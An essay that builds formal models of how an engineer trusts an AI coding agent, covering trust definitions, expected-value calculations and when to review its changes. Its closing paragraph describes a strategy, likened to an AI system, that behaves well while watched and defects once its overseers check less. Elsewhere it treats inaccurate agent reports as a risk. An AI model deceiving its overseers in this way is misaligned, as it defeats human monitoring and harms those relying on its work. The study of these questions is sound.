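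Trust in one party can still affect trust in another. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which compares a university's own chatbot with ChatGPT, cites earlier evidence that customers' trust in a company influences their trust in its service chatbot. A modeler can allow for this by treating the engineer's opinion of the vendor as one source of her expectation about the agent.

### Trust in a whole organisation

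Sometimes the trustor cannot say whom she is trusting. Walker called one such case default trust, meaning trust in "the reliable good order and safety of an environment". Kearns illustrates it with a passenger who buys a ticket, passes through security and then loses her seat because the airline has sold it twice. She is outraged, though she has never met the ticketing agents or software engineers responsible. For Walker, such trust is diffuse. The passenger expects proper service from the airline as a way of organising people, rather than specific actions from specific employees.

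An engineer can trust an AI vendor's service in the same way, without knowing how many agents worked on her change or who set them up. Walker limited default trust to the people in an organisation, but the philosophers Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani extended it to networks of artificial agents, and Kearns also rejects the limit. A driver at a junction might face a Tesla with a tinted windscreen and its right indicator on. If she drives straight ahead, she counts on the Tesla to turn right, though she cannot see whether a person or the Autopilot software is steering. It would be strange if she trusted the Tesla's driver when a person was steering but trusted nothing when Autopilot was. She has the same information and the same decision to make in both cases, so a model of her decision should accept either the person or the software as the trustee. Kearns excludes the car's designers as possible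 trustees because they make no difference to this particular turn, but that seems hasty, since they decided how the software would behave at junctions.

A modeler can therefore treat a whole service as the trustee, but this loses some detail. After a bad change, an engineer with a single expectation for the service can only lower that expectation. If she has separate expectations for the writing agent and the reviewing agent, she can ask which one failed and replace it.

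### The task

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Alon Jacovi, Ana Marasović and colleagues argue that whenever people trust an AI system, they believe it will uphold a particular set of contracts. They take this idea from Hawley's account of commitment. A contract may be implicit between the user and the system, but anyone discussing the user's trust has to state it.

Correct output is only one possible contract. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI list requirements such as privacy, transparency and accountability, and Jacovi and colleagues suggest that each can specify a contract. A system can also be useful for something other than its original purpose. A model that classifies medical samples too poorly for diagnosis may still reveal correlations that point researchers to possible causes of a disease, so someone could reasonably trust it for the research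 but not for diagnosis.

The engineer's trust in her agent also involves several contracts. Suppose she assigns a probability of 0.95 that the change does what she asked, 0.95 that it leaves customers' data intact, and 0.9 that the agent's report is accurate. If the three are independent, the probability that the agent keeps all of them is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.81. If failures tend to occur together, it could be as high as 0.9. A researcher who asked her only whether the change would do what she asked would record 0.95 and overestimate her willingness to merge it.

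Jacovi and colleagues prefer the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. This adds a second party, because the engineer predicts what the agent will do but can hold only the vendor to an obligation. We need only the prediction to model her decision to merge. The claim that *all* trust in AI is contractual is also less informative than it looks. The agent that updates the documentation without being asked has made no commitment to do so. If the engineer creates an implicit contract by habitually counting on those updates, then every case of reliance involves a contract, and contracts no longer distinguish trust from reliance, which Hawley meant commitment to do. For a modeler, the useful part of the argument is the requirement that the contract be stated.

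Stating it may not be enough, as an example from the same paper shows. A classifier that chooses between two answers is right half the time, no better than a coin toss, so it seems that nobody should trust it to be correct. But its errors may follow a pattern. Suppose it predicts whether loan applicants will repay, half of the applicants are salaried and half self-employed, and it is right about 90% of the salaried and 10% of the self-employed. A loan officer who knows only the overall figure has no reason to consult it. Once an explanation of the model reveals the pattern, she can rely on it for salaried applicants. (For the self-employed, she could do well by assuming the opposite of what it predicts.)

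The loan officer example shows that a single accuracy figure can hide cases in which trust would be well placed. When she learned the pattern, her estimate of the classifier's accuracy for salaried applicants rose from 0.5 to 0.9, although it had classified 90% of them correctly all along. The contract, a correct prediction, also stayed the same, but she could now distinguish the conditions under which the classifier would fulfil it. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user can tell the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong, and is not trust in its general performance. This is an overstatement, because a classifier that is right 99% of the time gives the loan officer good reason to rely on it even if its errors look random to her.

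### The conditions

Kearns concludes that trust is a four-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X in context C. Kearns had lent a car to an English friend who had recently got an American driving licence in a quiet suburb. In San Francisco the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street and nearly hit the oncoming traffic. Kearns still lets him drive alone in the suburb but now goes with him in the city. The question "Do you trust your friend to drive your car?" specifies a trustor, a trustee and an action, but it has no correct yes-or-no answer because it leaves out the context.

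Bauer considers adding context to his three elements but decides against it, because it would complicate a simple definition and because he regards context as a cause of trust and trustworthiness, not a part of either. On this view, city traffic makes the friend less likely to drive safely and lowers Kearns's estimate of that likelihood, just as a sleepless night might. It is sensible to keep causes out of the definition, but adding a context term doesn't have to bring them in. A researcher can measure trust the same way in the suburb and in the city, then ask why the results differ.

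Another objection is that a sufficiently detailed action already contains its context. On this view, driving-in-the-suburb and driving-in-the-city are different actions, and Kearns trusts the friend to do only the first. Kearns replies that such descriptions have no natural end. The philosopher Anthony Kenny remarked that one could add detail to "Brutus killed Caesar" until the sentence described the whole history of the world. Kearns also defines a context as a set of facts about the trustor and of her beliefs about the trustee, the action and the trustee's record. Her beliefs are not part of what the trustee does, so they don't belong in a description of his action.

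The second reply succeeds only because Kearns's definition of context combines the circumstances in which the trustee acts with evidence about the trustee, and a model should separate these. Traffic and rain are circumstances, and they fit easily into a description of the friend's driving. The belief that he is a beginner is evidence about him. The definition also leaves out circumstances that the trustor does not know about, which a model needs in order to represent mistaken trust. If someone reorganises the database overnight without telling the engineer, the agent becomes less likely to succeed, but her trust stays the same.

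A model of trust should include the circumstances, but for a single decision it makes little difference where the modeler puts them. Suppose the engineer's trust in the agent is 0.95 for code that has automatic tests and 0.6 for code that does not. The modeler can write this as one task under two conditions, as two separate tasks, or as a level of trust that changes with the context. In each case, if the threshold for merging a change unread is 0.71, the engineer should merge changes to tested code unread and read changes to untested code. If the modeler leaves the circumstances out, and 80% of the agent's changes are to tested code, the overall figure is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88. An engineer who used this figure for every change would merge them all unread, including those to untested code.

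The choice matters more once the engineer learns from experience. If the model treats work on tested and untested code as unrelated tasks, she learns nothing about the untested code from 100 good changes to the tested code. If it has a single level of trust for both, one failure in the untested code also lowers her trust in the agent's work on the tested code. A separate term for conditions lets the modeler specify how much the engineer learns about one part of the code from the agent's work on another. This is the best reason to accept Kearns's fourth place.

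Bauer's worry about complexity still applies, because every condition divides the agent's record into smaller groups. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, so a record of 200 changes would leave most of them with no cases. The modeler should include only conditions that clearly affect the agent's chance of success. Conditions that affect only the stakes, such as a release on a Friday evening when nobody is there to repair a failure, belong in the threshold.

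### Whether an updated system is the same trustee

Unlike a colleague, who is the same person after a week's holiday, a coding agent may be running on a different model after a weekend while keeping the same name. An engineer who has used it before then has to decide whether the record she remembers belongs to the agent she is using now.

Regulators face a similar problem. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must have them assessed before sale, monitor them afterwards, and have them assessed again after a "substantial modification". Ferrario (2026) points out in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that these rules require someone to judge whether an updated system is still the same system.

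Ferrario's answer builds on work by Carrara and Vermaas, who hold that an artefact's identity depends on what it is designed to do and on the standards of the setting in which people use it. Its parts can change without making it a different artefact. For AI systems, Ferrario expresses those standards as a trustworthiness profile, a list of the requirements a system must meet to count as working properly, such as accuracy and fairness. A trustworthiness level summarises how well the system meets these requirements at a given time. A system is the same at two times if its function, profile and level are the same at both.

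In one of Ferrario's cases, a system sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many older patients, unlike those in the data used to develop the system. The provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, and insists it is still the same system. The hospital's own engineers also modify it. Its accuracy stays stable, but many clinicians think it has become a different system, and some stop trusting it. By Ferrario's criteria the clinicians are probably right, because the new constraints and explanations alter the profile. It would remain the same system only if its documentation had provided for such changes and its level had been maintained.

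The outbreak changed the conditions but not the trustee. Even if nobody had touched the software, its old record would have been a poor guide to its performance on the new patients. If a model represents changes to the trustee separately from changes to the conditions, we can use it to distinguish a hospital that needs to examine the update from one that needs to test the old system on older patients.

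The same criteria apply when comparing two copies at one time. In another of Ferrario's cases, officials want to buy two face-recognition systems from one vendor for two airports. Both use the same underlying models and passed the same tests, but one is faster and costs more. The officials consider them the same, since passengers are queuing anyway, but the vendor disagrees. Who is right depends on whether the profile includes speed as a requirement. The engineer has to make a similar judgement when a friend at another company praises "the same" agent, which may have different tools and permissions there.

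These criteria suit a regulator better than they suit the engineer. To establish that the updated agent is the same one, she would have to know that its trustworthiness level had not changed, which is what she hoped to learn from its record. The criteria also give a yes-or-no answer, but the agent's record can be more or less relevant after an update. Nearly all of it remains relevant if the update only changes how the agent formats its reports, while rather little may remain relevant if the update replaces the agent's underlying model. A formal model of her trust should therefore include the version in the trustee's description, with a separate assumption about how much one version's record reveals about the next.

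### The engineer's case in full

With these blanks filled, the engineer's case looks like this:

| Blank | What the engineer's case specifies |
|---|---|
| Trustor | The engineer who decides whether to merge the change |
| Trustee | The coding agent as her company has set it up, in the version released last week, with permission to edit code and run tests |
| Task | To deliver a change that does what she asked and leaves customers' data intact, with an accurate report of what it did |
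| Conditions | The change affects only code that has automatic tests, and the database is organised as it was when she wrote the request |

Her trust is the probability, say 0.8, that she gives to the agent performing this task under these conditions. The figure does not cover the vendor's handling of her company's code, or the agent's work on code without tests. Her customers rely on her company and are not the trustors here. They may view the company as other Americans view businesses in general. Only 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, according to Gallup (2026).

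If the vendor installs a new model, she has to reconsider the 0.8. If a colleague gives the agent 0.6, the two of them can check whether he trusts the same agent less or is thinking of a different version, task or part of the code.

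## Writing the shared features as a formula

Once the engineer has specified the trustee, the task and the conditions, she can give her trust a value such as 0.8. But the number alone does not show how the value depends on what the agent might do, or why it should change if she moves to a less reliable server. *A Formal Model of Trust Based on Outcomes* (Bhattacharya, Devinney and Pillutla, 1998) builds the value from separate parts, which correspond to the four features that most definitions share.

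### Building the formula

Kearns restates the version of the model in which the trustor acts first. The trustor chooses an action, a₁, which for the engineer is merging the change unread. The trustee has several possible actions, and a₂ stands for any one of them. For example, the agent might deliver a sound change or a faulty one.

The trustor does not know which action the trustee will take, so she forms a conjecture c(a₂ | a₁), the probability she gives to the trustee's action a₂ if she herself takes action a₁. For each a₁, her probabilities for all the trustee's possible actions add up to 1.

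The two actions may not determine the outcome, since a sound change can fail when a server breaks down. The function F(x; a₁, a₂) therefore gives the probability of each outcome x given the two actions. Finally, μ measures how good an outcome is for the trustor, and an outcome is favourable if its μ is greater than zero.

Trust, T, is the probability of a favourable outcome given the trustor's action:

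T = Pr(μ > 0 | a₁).

To calculate it, we take each of the trustee's possible actions, multiply its probability by the chance that it leads to a favourable outcome, and add up the results:

T = Σ F(x; a₁, a₂) · c(a₂ | a₁), summed over every action a₂ and every favourable outcome x.

The sum should include only favourable outcomes, because T is defined as the probability that μ is above zero. Kearns describes the sum as covering all potential outcomes, but it would then always equal 1, since some outcome is certain to occur, and the engineer would trust her worst agent as completely as her best.

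The formula now includes all four shared features. The expectation is c, the outcome that matters is x with its value μ, the other party's action is a₂, and the uncertainty is in both c and F.

The formula is slightly narrower than the verbal definition, which also covers "nonnegative" outcomes. If the engineer trusts the agent to leave the customer database alone, μ is never above zero, so T is 0 even if she is sure the agent will not touch it. To include such cases, a modeler can count an outcome as favourable when μ is zero or more.

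### The engineer's numbers

Suppose the agent has done well for some months, and the engineer now assigns a probability of 0.95 to its latest change being sound. She assigns 0.04 to an open fault, which makes the program fail visibly as soon as it runs, and 0.01 to a hidden fault, which passes every test and slowly corrupts customers' data.

A sound change leads to a good outcome 99% of the time. A change with an open fault does so 50% of the time, because the automatic tests catch half of these faults, which the agent then repairs at no cost to her. A change with a hidden fault never leads to a good outcome.

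| What the agent delivered | Her conjecture, c | Chance of a good outcome, from F | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound change | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.9405 |
| A change with an open fault | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.0200 |
| A change with a hidden fault | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (T) | 1 | | 0.9605 |

Her trust is about 96%. If every sound change worked and every faulty one failed, her trust would be 95%, the probability that the agent does its job. In that case, the formula reduces to Gambetta and Bauer's definition of trust.

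In the general case, T also includes help from sources other than the agent. Of the engineer's 0.9605, 0.02 comes from changes that the agent got wrong and the tests caught. That 0.02 is confidence in the tests, so a modeler who wants to know how far the engineer trusts the agent itself should report c as well as T.

### Why 96% trust can be a bad bet

The engineer should not merge this change, although she is 96% sure of a good outcome. A good outcome saves her 2 hours, and an ordinary bad one costs her 5. A hidden fault costs 400 hours, because she has to reconstruct months of customers' data. Ordinary bad outcomes have a probability of 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.0295, so her expected result in hours is

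0.9605 × 2 − 0.0295 × 5 − 0.01 × 400 ≈ −2.2.

Suppose another agent makes more ordinary mistakes but never leaves a hidden fault. She expects a good outcome from it only 90% of the time, and she would lose 5 hours to each bad one. Merging its changes unread would gain her 0.90 × 2 − 0.10 × 5 = 1.3 hours on average. If she chose between the two agents by comparing T, she would choose the wrong one.

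The model contains the information she needs but discards it at the last step. The value μ is −5 for an ordinary bad outcome and −400 for a hidden fault, but T depends only on whether μ is above zero. The remedy is to keep the size of μ and calculate the expected value of her action:

V(a₁) = Σ μ(x) · F(x; a₁, a₂) · c(a₂ | a₁).

This sum includes all outcomes, good and bad. She should merge the change if V is higher for merging than for her best alternative.

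Coleman's condition gives the same answer if L is the average loss. She loses an average of 105 hours when the outcome is bad, so the threshold is 105/107, or about 0.98, just above her trust of 0.96. But she cannot work out that average without knowing how likely each kind of failure is.

It is better to let T stand for trust and V for the decision to rely. If a modeler defined trust as V, the engineer's trust in the agent would change whenever the stakes did. For example, if a new backup system cut the time lost to a hidden fault from 400 hours to 100, V would rise to about 0.8 hours and she should merge the change, but she would have learned nothing new about the agent.

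Experiments by Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, also support this separation. Participants recruited online had to escape a simulated maze and could choose to follow a robot guide. In one version, they could earn a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly. After the robot had guided them badly, they tended to report less trust in it, but many followed it again in the next round. The researchers concluded from participants' comments that those who did not trust the robot still thought it better than no guide.

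In another version, the researchers told participants that their character would survive only if it found the exit in time. One failure by the robot then reduced following by 50%, compared with 30% in the bonus version, and the drop roughly matched the change in trust that people reported. Following the robot was therefore a fairly accurate measure of trust in the emergency version but not in the bonus version. The results also suggest that the kind of loss matters as well as its size, since the death of a simulated character affected people more than a real dollar did. A model that measures everything in hours may miss such differences.

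### What F and c each miss alone

In Kearns's account, Bhattacharya and colleagues thought economists paid too much attention to F and psychologists too much to c. Economists studied the constraints of a situation and neglected the relationship between the parties. Many psychologists treated trustworthiness as part of a person's character and so neglected the situation.

If the engineer considered only F, she would know what follows from each kind of change but not how often the agent makes each kind. She could not distinguish her current agent from one whose changes are sound only 60% of the time and openly faulty 39% of the time. For that agent, T is 0.79.

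If she considered only c, she would miss a change in circumstances. Suppose her company moves the product to an unreliable server, where only 80% of sound changes work. Her opinion of the agent stays the same, but T falls to 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.02 = 0.78. The two falls in T are almost equal, but a better agent would fix the first and a better server the second.

The fields don't divide as neatly as this suggests. Gambetta's probability, the best-known definition in the economic tradition, is a conjecture about what another person will do, so it is a form of c. Mayer and colleagues, on the psychologists' side, compare trust with the risk in the situation.

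People deciding whether to trust someone seem to neglect c. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* reports two trust-game experiments on how trustors respond to temptation, meaning what the other player stands to gain by not reciprocating. Temptation makes reciprocity less likely, yet in one experiment trustors often decided without looking up the payoffs that would have revealed the temptation. In the other, they understood this effect but underestimated it, and they did not take full account of their own expectations when they decided. Trustors concentrated on what they themselves might win or lose.

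An engineer who thought this way would focus on the 2 hours and the 400 hours, and might never ask whether the vendor profits from an agent that reports success too readily. She can use the formula to see what she is neglecting, but it may predict her behavior poorly.

### Trust as a set of beliefs and a goal

Castelfranchi and Falcone model trust in terms of the trustor's goals and beliefs. In their view, only someone who has both can trust, because a person who wants nothing has no reason to care what the trustee does. The trustor must believe that the trustee can do what she needs, that he will do it, and that she depends on him or is at least better off relying on him. If the trustee has a mind, she must also believe that he intends to act, will not change his mind, and is confident that he can do it.

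They calculate the degree of trust by multiplying the strengths of three beliefs:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness.

Opportunity covers the circumstances, and willingness is itself the product of intention and persistence. The engineer can use the formula without deciding whether her agent has intentions. She can ask whether it has the files and permissions it needs, whether it can write this sort of code, and whether it will finish the task rather than, say, abandon the slow tests halfway.

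Suppose she gives one agent 0.80 for opportunity and 0.95 for both ability and willingness, and gives another 0.80 for ability and 0.95 for both opportunity and willingness. Her degree of trust in each is 0.72, but she can help the first by granting a missing permission, while the second needs an easier task. Castelfranchi and Falcone call confidence in the trustee's own qualities internal trust and confidence in the circumstances external trust. They add that people may rely on one trustee and not the other even when the overall probability is the same.

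Multiplying the three numbers is correct only if they are independent, which Castelfranchi and Falcone assume. But they also point out that someone who trusts a person's abilities will trust him to deal with obstacles and create opportunities. For example, a capable agent that lacks a permission may notice and ask for it. Bad circumstances would then hinder a capable agent less than a weak one, and the product would be too low for the capable agent.

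Castelfranchi and Falcone also separate trust from the decision to rely. Trust comes in degrees, but the engineer either delegates the task or does not. Her decision depends on the possible gain and loss and on her attitude to risk, which may include a limit on the loss she will accept. If a possible loss exceeds that limit, she does not delegate, however unlikely the loss or large the gain.

Such a limit can lead to a different decision from V. If the chance of a hidden fault were 1 in 100,000, the fault would subtract only 0.004 hours from V, or about 14 seconds, and judged by V alone, she should merge the change. But if her company could not survive a 400-hour repair, she might reasonably refuse. Applied strictly, however, the limit would stop her from releasing any code, including her own, because every change has some tiny chance of causing a disaster. A modeler who adopts the limit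 should state a probability below which it does not apply.

### Trust as a pattern of outcomes

Wagner and Arkin (2011) wanted robots to recognise situations that require trust. They define trust as the trustor's belief that the trustee will act in a way that reduces a risk the trustor has taken. They represent a situation as an outcome matrix, a table of what each party receives for every combination of actions. In their matrix for the trust fall, the person who leans back gets 6 if her partner catches her and −6 if he does not. If she stays upright, she gets 0 whatever he does.

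They derive five conditions from the definition:

1. The trustee does not act before the trustor.
2. If the trustor chooses the trusting action, her outcome depends on what the trustee does.
3. If she chooses the other action, her outcome does not depend on him.
4. She prefers fulfilled trust to not trusting, and not trusting to broken trust.
5. She believes that the trustee is likely enough to fulfil her trust.

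She trusts him if all five conditions hold and she chooses the trusting action.

The engineer's case meets most of these conditions. She gains 2 hours if the change works, loses at least 5 if it does not, and gets 0 without the agent. But the agent wrote the change before she decided whether to merge it, which violates the condition on timing. In the 2018 version, Wagner and colleagues require only that the trustor act without knowing what the trustee will do. This condition is better because an engineer who has not read a finished change knows no more about its quality than she did before the agent wrote it.

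The conditions exclude situations in which the trustor has nothing to lose. In one of Wagner and Arkin's examples, she gets 13 if both parties cooperate and 6 otherwise, so she can safely cooperate without trusting the other party.

Wagner and Arkin's treatment of the Prisoner's Dilemma is less convincing. In their version, each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 12 and the other gets 0. They call this a borderline case that would require trust if they changed the 8 to a 9 and adjusted their limits on how much an outcome may vary. But a player would still get 12 by defecting against a cooperative partner, which is more than the 9 she would get from fulfilled trust. Defecting against a cooperative partner pays more in any Prisoner's Dilemma, so the condition on her preferences always fails.

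The requirement of a safe alternative may be too strict. Suppose the engineer has to deliver code in a language she cannot write, and can only choose between two agents. Both options are risky, so the situation does not meet the requirement, but most people would probably say she trusts the agent she picks. Wagner and Arkin call this forced trust and suggest that it may be a separate type.

Wagner and colleagues tested the conditions on 128 people recruited online. The participants read short stories in which characters made decisions about investing, finding their way or hiring, and judged whether each decision indicated trust. Their judgments matched the conditions in 93% of responses to stories that met the conditions, but in only 66% of responses to stories that did not. The conditions therefore pick out clear cases of trust well but exclude many cases that people also call trust.

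The 2018 version also adds a measure of risk. The trustor multiplies each possible loss by its probability, adds up the results, and compares the total with the risk she is prepared to accept. A loss is the difference between fulfilled and broken trust, so it is 7 hours for an ordinary bad outcome and 402 for a hidden fault. The engineer's risk is 0.0295 × 7 + 0.01 × 402, or about 4.2 hours.

If she accepts a risk of up to 2 hours, the amount she gains from a good outcome, she will always make the same decision as she would by calculating V, because V is 2 minus the risk (here, 2 − 4.2 = −2.2). If she is more cautious, she can set a lower limit, so the modeler can use the risk formula to add caution to expected value.

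The three designs retain the shared features in different ways:

| Feature | Bhattacharya and colleagues | Castelfranchi and Falcone | Wagner and Arkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | A probability for each of the trustee's actions | Beliefs about opportunity, ability and willingness | A sufficiently high probability that the trustee fulfils trust |
| Outcome | Favourable or not | A goal, whose value affects the decision | A value for each combination of actions |
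| Another's action | Any number of possible actions | One action that serves the goal | Two possible actions, one of which fulfils trust |
| Uncertainty | About the trustee's action and about its result | About each belief | About the trustee's action only |
| Decision to rely | Left out | Separate from trust | Choosing the trusting action |

The model of Bhattacharya and colleagues is the best starting point for the engineer's problem because it allows several kinds of failure and separates the agent's work from what happens afterwards. It needs outcome values like those in Wagner and Arkin's matrix, and a separate decision like Castelfranchi and Falcone's.

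### Parents, shopkeepers and infants

Kearns objects that theories of this kind make trust rise and fall with the expectation of a good outcome, even in cases of therapeutic trust. In one of Kearns's examples, taken from Holton, a shopkeeper hires a former petty criminal and trusts him in order to draw him back into the moral community, although the man has not shown that he is reliable.

The example of the parents who lend their teenager the car shows a further problem with the formula. Lending it makes him more responsible, so the parents are better off by 6 if he takes care of the car and by 1 if he does not. Since μ is above zero for both outcomes, T is 1. The formula therefore implies that the parents trust him completely even though they expect him to misuse the car.

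The modeler can avoid this absurd result by letting the task determine which outcomes count as favourable. The parents' trust is then 0.4, the probability that he takes care of the car. The benefit to his character counts only in V, which is still 3.

The engineer's case needs the same correction. If the vendor promised compensation worth 500 hours for any hidden fault, the engineer would come out 100 hours ahead whenever the agent corrupted her customers' data, and T would rise from 0.96 to 0.97 under the original formula. The promise is a good reason to merge the change, but it does not make the agent more likely to do the task.

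Some philosophers would still say that the shopkeeper trusts his new employee, however low T is. But the formula can at least allow for the effect of handing over the keys, because c depends on the trustor's own action. The shopkeeper might put the chance that the employee will act honestly at 0.4 if he hands him the keys and at 0.3 if he watches him all day.

Kearns's other objection is that infants trust their caretakers without making any calculation. An infant does not choose between relying on its mother and doing something else, so it has no a₁. A modeler could try to infer c from the infant's behaviour, such as whether it stops crying when it hears her footsteps, but that value would be an observer's description and would play no part in any decision by the infant. The simpler reply is that the model covers only decisions to rely, so it leaves infants out.

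## Adding what the trustor does: relying and checking

The formula for trust, T, gives the probability of a good outcome once the trustor has chosen an action, but it does not predict which action she will choose. Suppose the engineer can read the agent's change before merging it. Reading takes an hour and catches 90% of hidden faults, and each fault she catches takes 5 hours of her time instead of 400. T is 0.96 whether or not she reads the change, because losing 5 hours to a fault is still a bad outcome. An engineer who reads every line and one who reads nothing can therefore have the same T, although most people would say the second trusts the agent more.

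The model cannot replace the trustor's expectation with her action, because people sometimes trust without relying or rely without trusting. For example, *How much do you trust me?* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2023) mentions a trustor who relies on someone with a bad record because she has no alternative and can do little to monitor him. The model therefore needs the trustor's expectation, the actions open to her, and a rule that connects them.

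### Trust as checking less

Several authors connect trust with not checking. Dasgupta, quoted by Loi and colleagues, placed trust "before one can monitor the actions" of others, and Gambetta did much the same, but this describes only when trust occurs. Baier went further in a late comment on O'Neill's work, writing that trust itself involves doing less monitoring and auditing.

Taddeo (2010), in *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, treats saving effort as central to trust. The paper describes "e-trust" between artificial agents, such as a program that buys goods from another program. The buyer calculates the share of the seller's past actions that succeeded and trusts the seller if that share is above a threshold. It can then buy without gathering more information or supervising the sale. For Taddeo, e-trust is a property of the purchase that reduces the effort the buyer has to make. If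 it were a separate relation between the two programs, the buyer would have to trust the seller with every other task as well.

Taddeo also gives a formula, y = (1 − 2x)³, in which x is the share of its resources that the trustor spends and y is its level of trust. Trust is 1 if the trustor spends nothing, 0 if it spends half, and −1, or complete distrust, if it spends everything. The exponent is meant to reflect how friendly the setting is, and Taddeo allows other odd numbers. Spending a quarter gives 0.125 with an exponent of 3 but about 0.03 with an exponent of 5. The formula can therefore rank cases in one setting, but the exact values mean little.

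People often skip checks without having calculated anything. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, allow for this by building trust in layers. Someone has *simple trust* if she is willing to rely on the trustee and does not plan to gather or process more information about it. She has *reflective trust* if she believes that the trustee is trustworthy, meaning that it has properties that are good reasons to rely on it without checking. If she has both, her trust is *paradigmatic*. Applied to the engineer, the combinations look like this:

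| | She believes the agent is trustworthy | She does not believe this |
|---|---|---|
| She is willing to rely on it without checking | Paradigmatic trust: she knows its record and merges its changes unread | Simple trust only: she merges its changes unread but has formed no view of it |
| She is not willing | Reflective trust only: she thinks its record is excellent but cannot stop herself reading every line | No trust |

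Ferrario and colleagues call the two mixed cases deviant. To illustrate reflective trust alone, they describe two co-workers whose countries have been at war. Each has concluded from experience that the other is reliable, but neither can overcome an instinctive suspicion.

The table separates belief from action, as the model must, but simple trust is too broad a category. Ferrario and colleagues include people who skip checks because they are short of time, or because checking an AI system would mean studying computer science first. An engineer who merges an agent's change unread because the release is tonight would therefore have simple trust in the agent, although we know only that she relied on it without checking.

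In their 2023 paper, the same three researchers made trust a matter of degree. They start from the expected value in Coleman's condition, pG − (1 − p)L, and assume that p rises with how much the trustor plans to spend on monitoring. Trust falls as monitoring increases if her view of the trustee stays the same, and rises with expected value if the monitoring stays the same. In their example, a chief executive called Claire stands to gain $150,000 if her team's project succeeds and to lose $100,000 if it fails. She thinks success is 60% likely without monitoring and 86% likely if she spends $65,000 on it. Their formula puts her trust at 0.55, where 1 means relying on the team without monitoring.

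The monitoring raises the project's expected value by $65,000, from $50,000 to $115,000, which is exactly what the monitoring costs. Claire gains nothing on average by monitoring, so if she does it anyway, she is probably cautious or uneasy about her team. The figure of 0.55 for her trust is less informative than it looks because it depends on a parameter for how fast trust falls as monitoring grows, and another value that the researchers consider gives 0.43. They would estimate the parameter by asking Claire how much she trusts her team when she monitors it very little, so the measure of her trust depends partly on her own report.

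### Trust when checking is possible

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the trustee, whether or not the trustor can monitor it. This seems to conflict with the idea that trusting means checking less. Suppose a company requires its engineers to read every change an AI agent makes. If trust were reduced checking, an engineer who obeys this rule would have none. By Mayer and colleagues' definition, she may trust the agent a great deal, because she would be willing to merge its changes unread if the rule allowed it.

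The opposite problem arises when the trustor cannot check. An engineer without access to an agent's code reads none of it, whether or not she trusts the agent. How much she checks is evidence of her trust only if she is free to check more or less.

The two views are compatible if reduced checking is a sign of trust rather than trust itself. A modeler can then still define trust as a state of the trustor's mind and use the model to predict when the trustor will check. Such a model covers both the engineer who has to read everything and the one who cannot read anything.

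### The engineer's choice

Coleman's condition compares relying on someone with not relying on them. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, objects that models of this kind leave out the alternatives to trust, such as insurance and monitoring. In James's model, a principal who does not trust a worker pays to check his work rather than doing without him. The engineer can check the change by reading it, or she can discard it and write her own, which counts as 0.

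Merging the change unread costs her about 2.2 hours on average. If she reads it first, a hidden fault costs her 5 hours nine times out of ten and 400 hours otherwise, or 44.5 hours on average. If reading makes no difference to other faults, ordinary bad outcomes still have a probability of 0.0295, and the expected result in hours is

0.9605 × 2 − 0.0295 × 5 − 0.01 × 44.5 − 1 ≈ +0.3.

She should therefore read the change and then merge it.

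To find out when she could stop reading, let h be the probability of a hidden fault. Each hidden fault that she catches saves her 395 hours, so reading saves 0.9 × 395 × h = 355.5h hours on average, and it costs 1 hour. Merging unread is better than reading only if

h < 1/355.5 ≈ 0.28%.

Her estimate of 1% is more than three times too high for that. The table shows what she should do at other values of h, still assuming that 4% of changes have an open fault and that the automatic tests catch half of those faults.

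| Probability of a hidden fault | Merge unread (hours) | Read, then merge (hours) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +1.4 | +0.7 | Merge unread |
| 0.4% | +0.2 | +0.6 | Read, then merge |
| 1% | −2.2 | +0.3 | Read, then merge |
| 2% | −6.2 | −0.1 | Write it herself |

At 0.4%, merging unread has a positive expected value, so it passes Coleman's test, but she would do better to read the change. Passing the test is therefore not enough to justify skipping the check. The table also shows that small differences in belief can matter a lot, since T falls only from 0.97 to 0.95 between the first row and the last.

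In James's model, checking also changes what the trustee does, because a worker who may lose his wage if the principal catches him shirking is more likely to do the job. The engineer reads a change only after the agent has finished it, so the value of her reading comes only from the faults she finds. If agents worked more carefully when they expected a review, h would have to depend on whether she checks.

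By this calculation the engineer should read all such changes or none, since each carries the same risk. An occasional check makes sense, though, if it also tells her something about the changes she does not read. Other models let the amount of checking vary gradually. In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess 2026), a trustor checks more often the further the trustee falls short of the trustworthiness she needs, after allowing for the risk she accepts. The rate of checking grows with the square root of the shortfall, so a shortfall four times as large doubles the rate. Burgess gets the square root from an analogy with energy in physics, and it would need testing on people.

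### A strategy that checks less

Perret and colleagues, who measure trust by the reduction in checking, worked out when a trust-based strategy succeeds. Their trust-based player starts with Tit-for-Tat and checks its partner's move in every round, though each check reduces its payoff. Once it has seen three more cooperative moves than defections, it always cooperates, and checks only 25% of the time. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to Tit-for-Tat for the rest of the game.

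In the main examples, mutual cooperation earns each player 1 per round, each check subtracts 0.25 from the checking player's payoff, and a game lasts 50 rounds on average. With a partner who always cooperates, a Tit-for-Tat player loses 12.5 to checks over 50 rounds, while a trust-based player loses about 3.7.

A player who checks less often risks being exploited for longer. Perret and colleagues included a strategy that cooperates until the other player trusts it and then defects. Against a player who checks 25% of the time, it can defect for about four rounds before a check exposes it. If the player checks only 4% of the time, it can defect for about 21 rounds of a 50-round game. Perret and colleagues compare this strategy to an AI system that behaves well during training and pursues other goals once its developers relax their monitoring.

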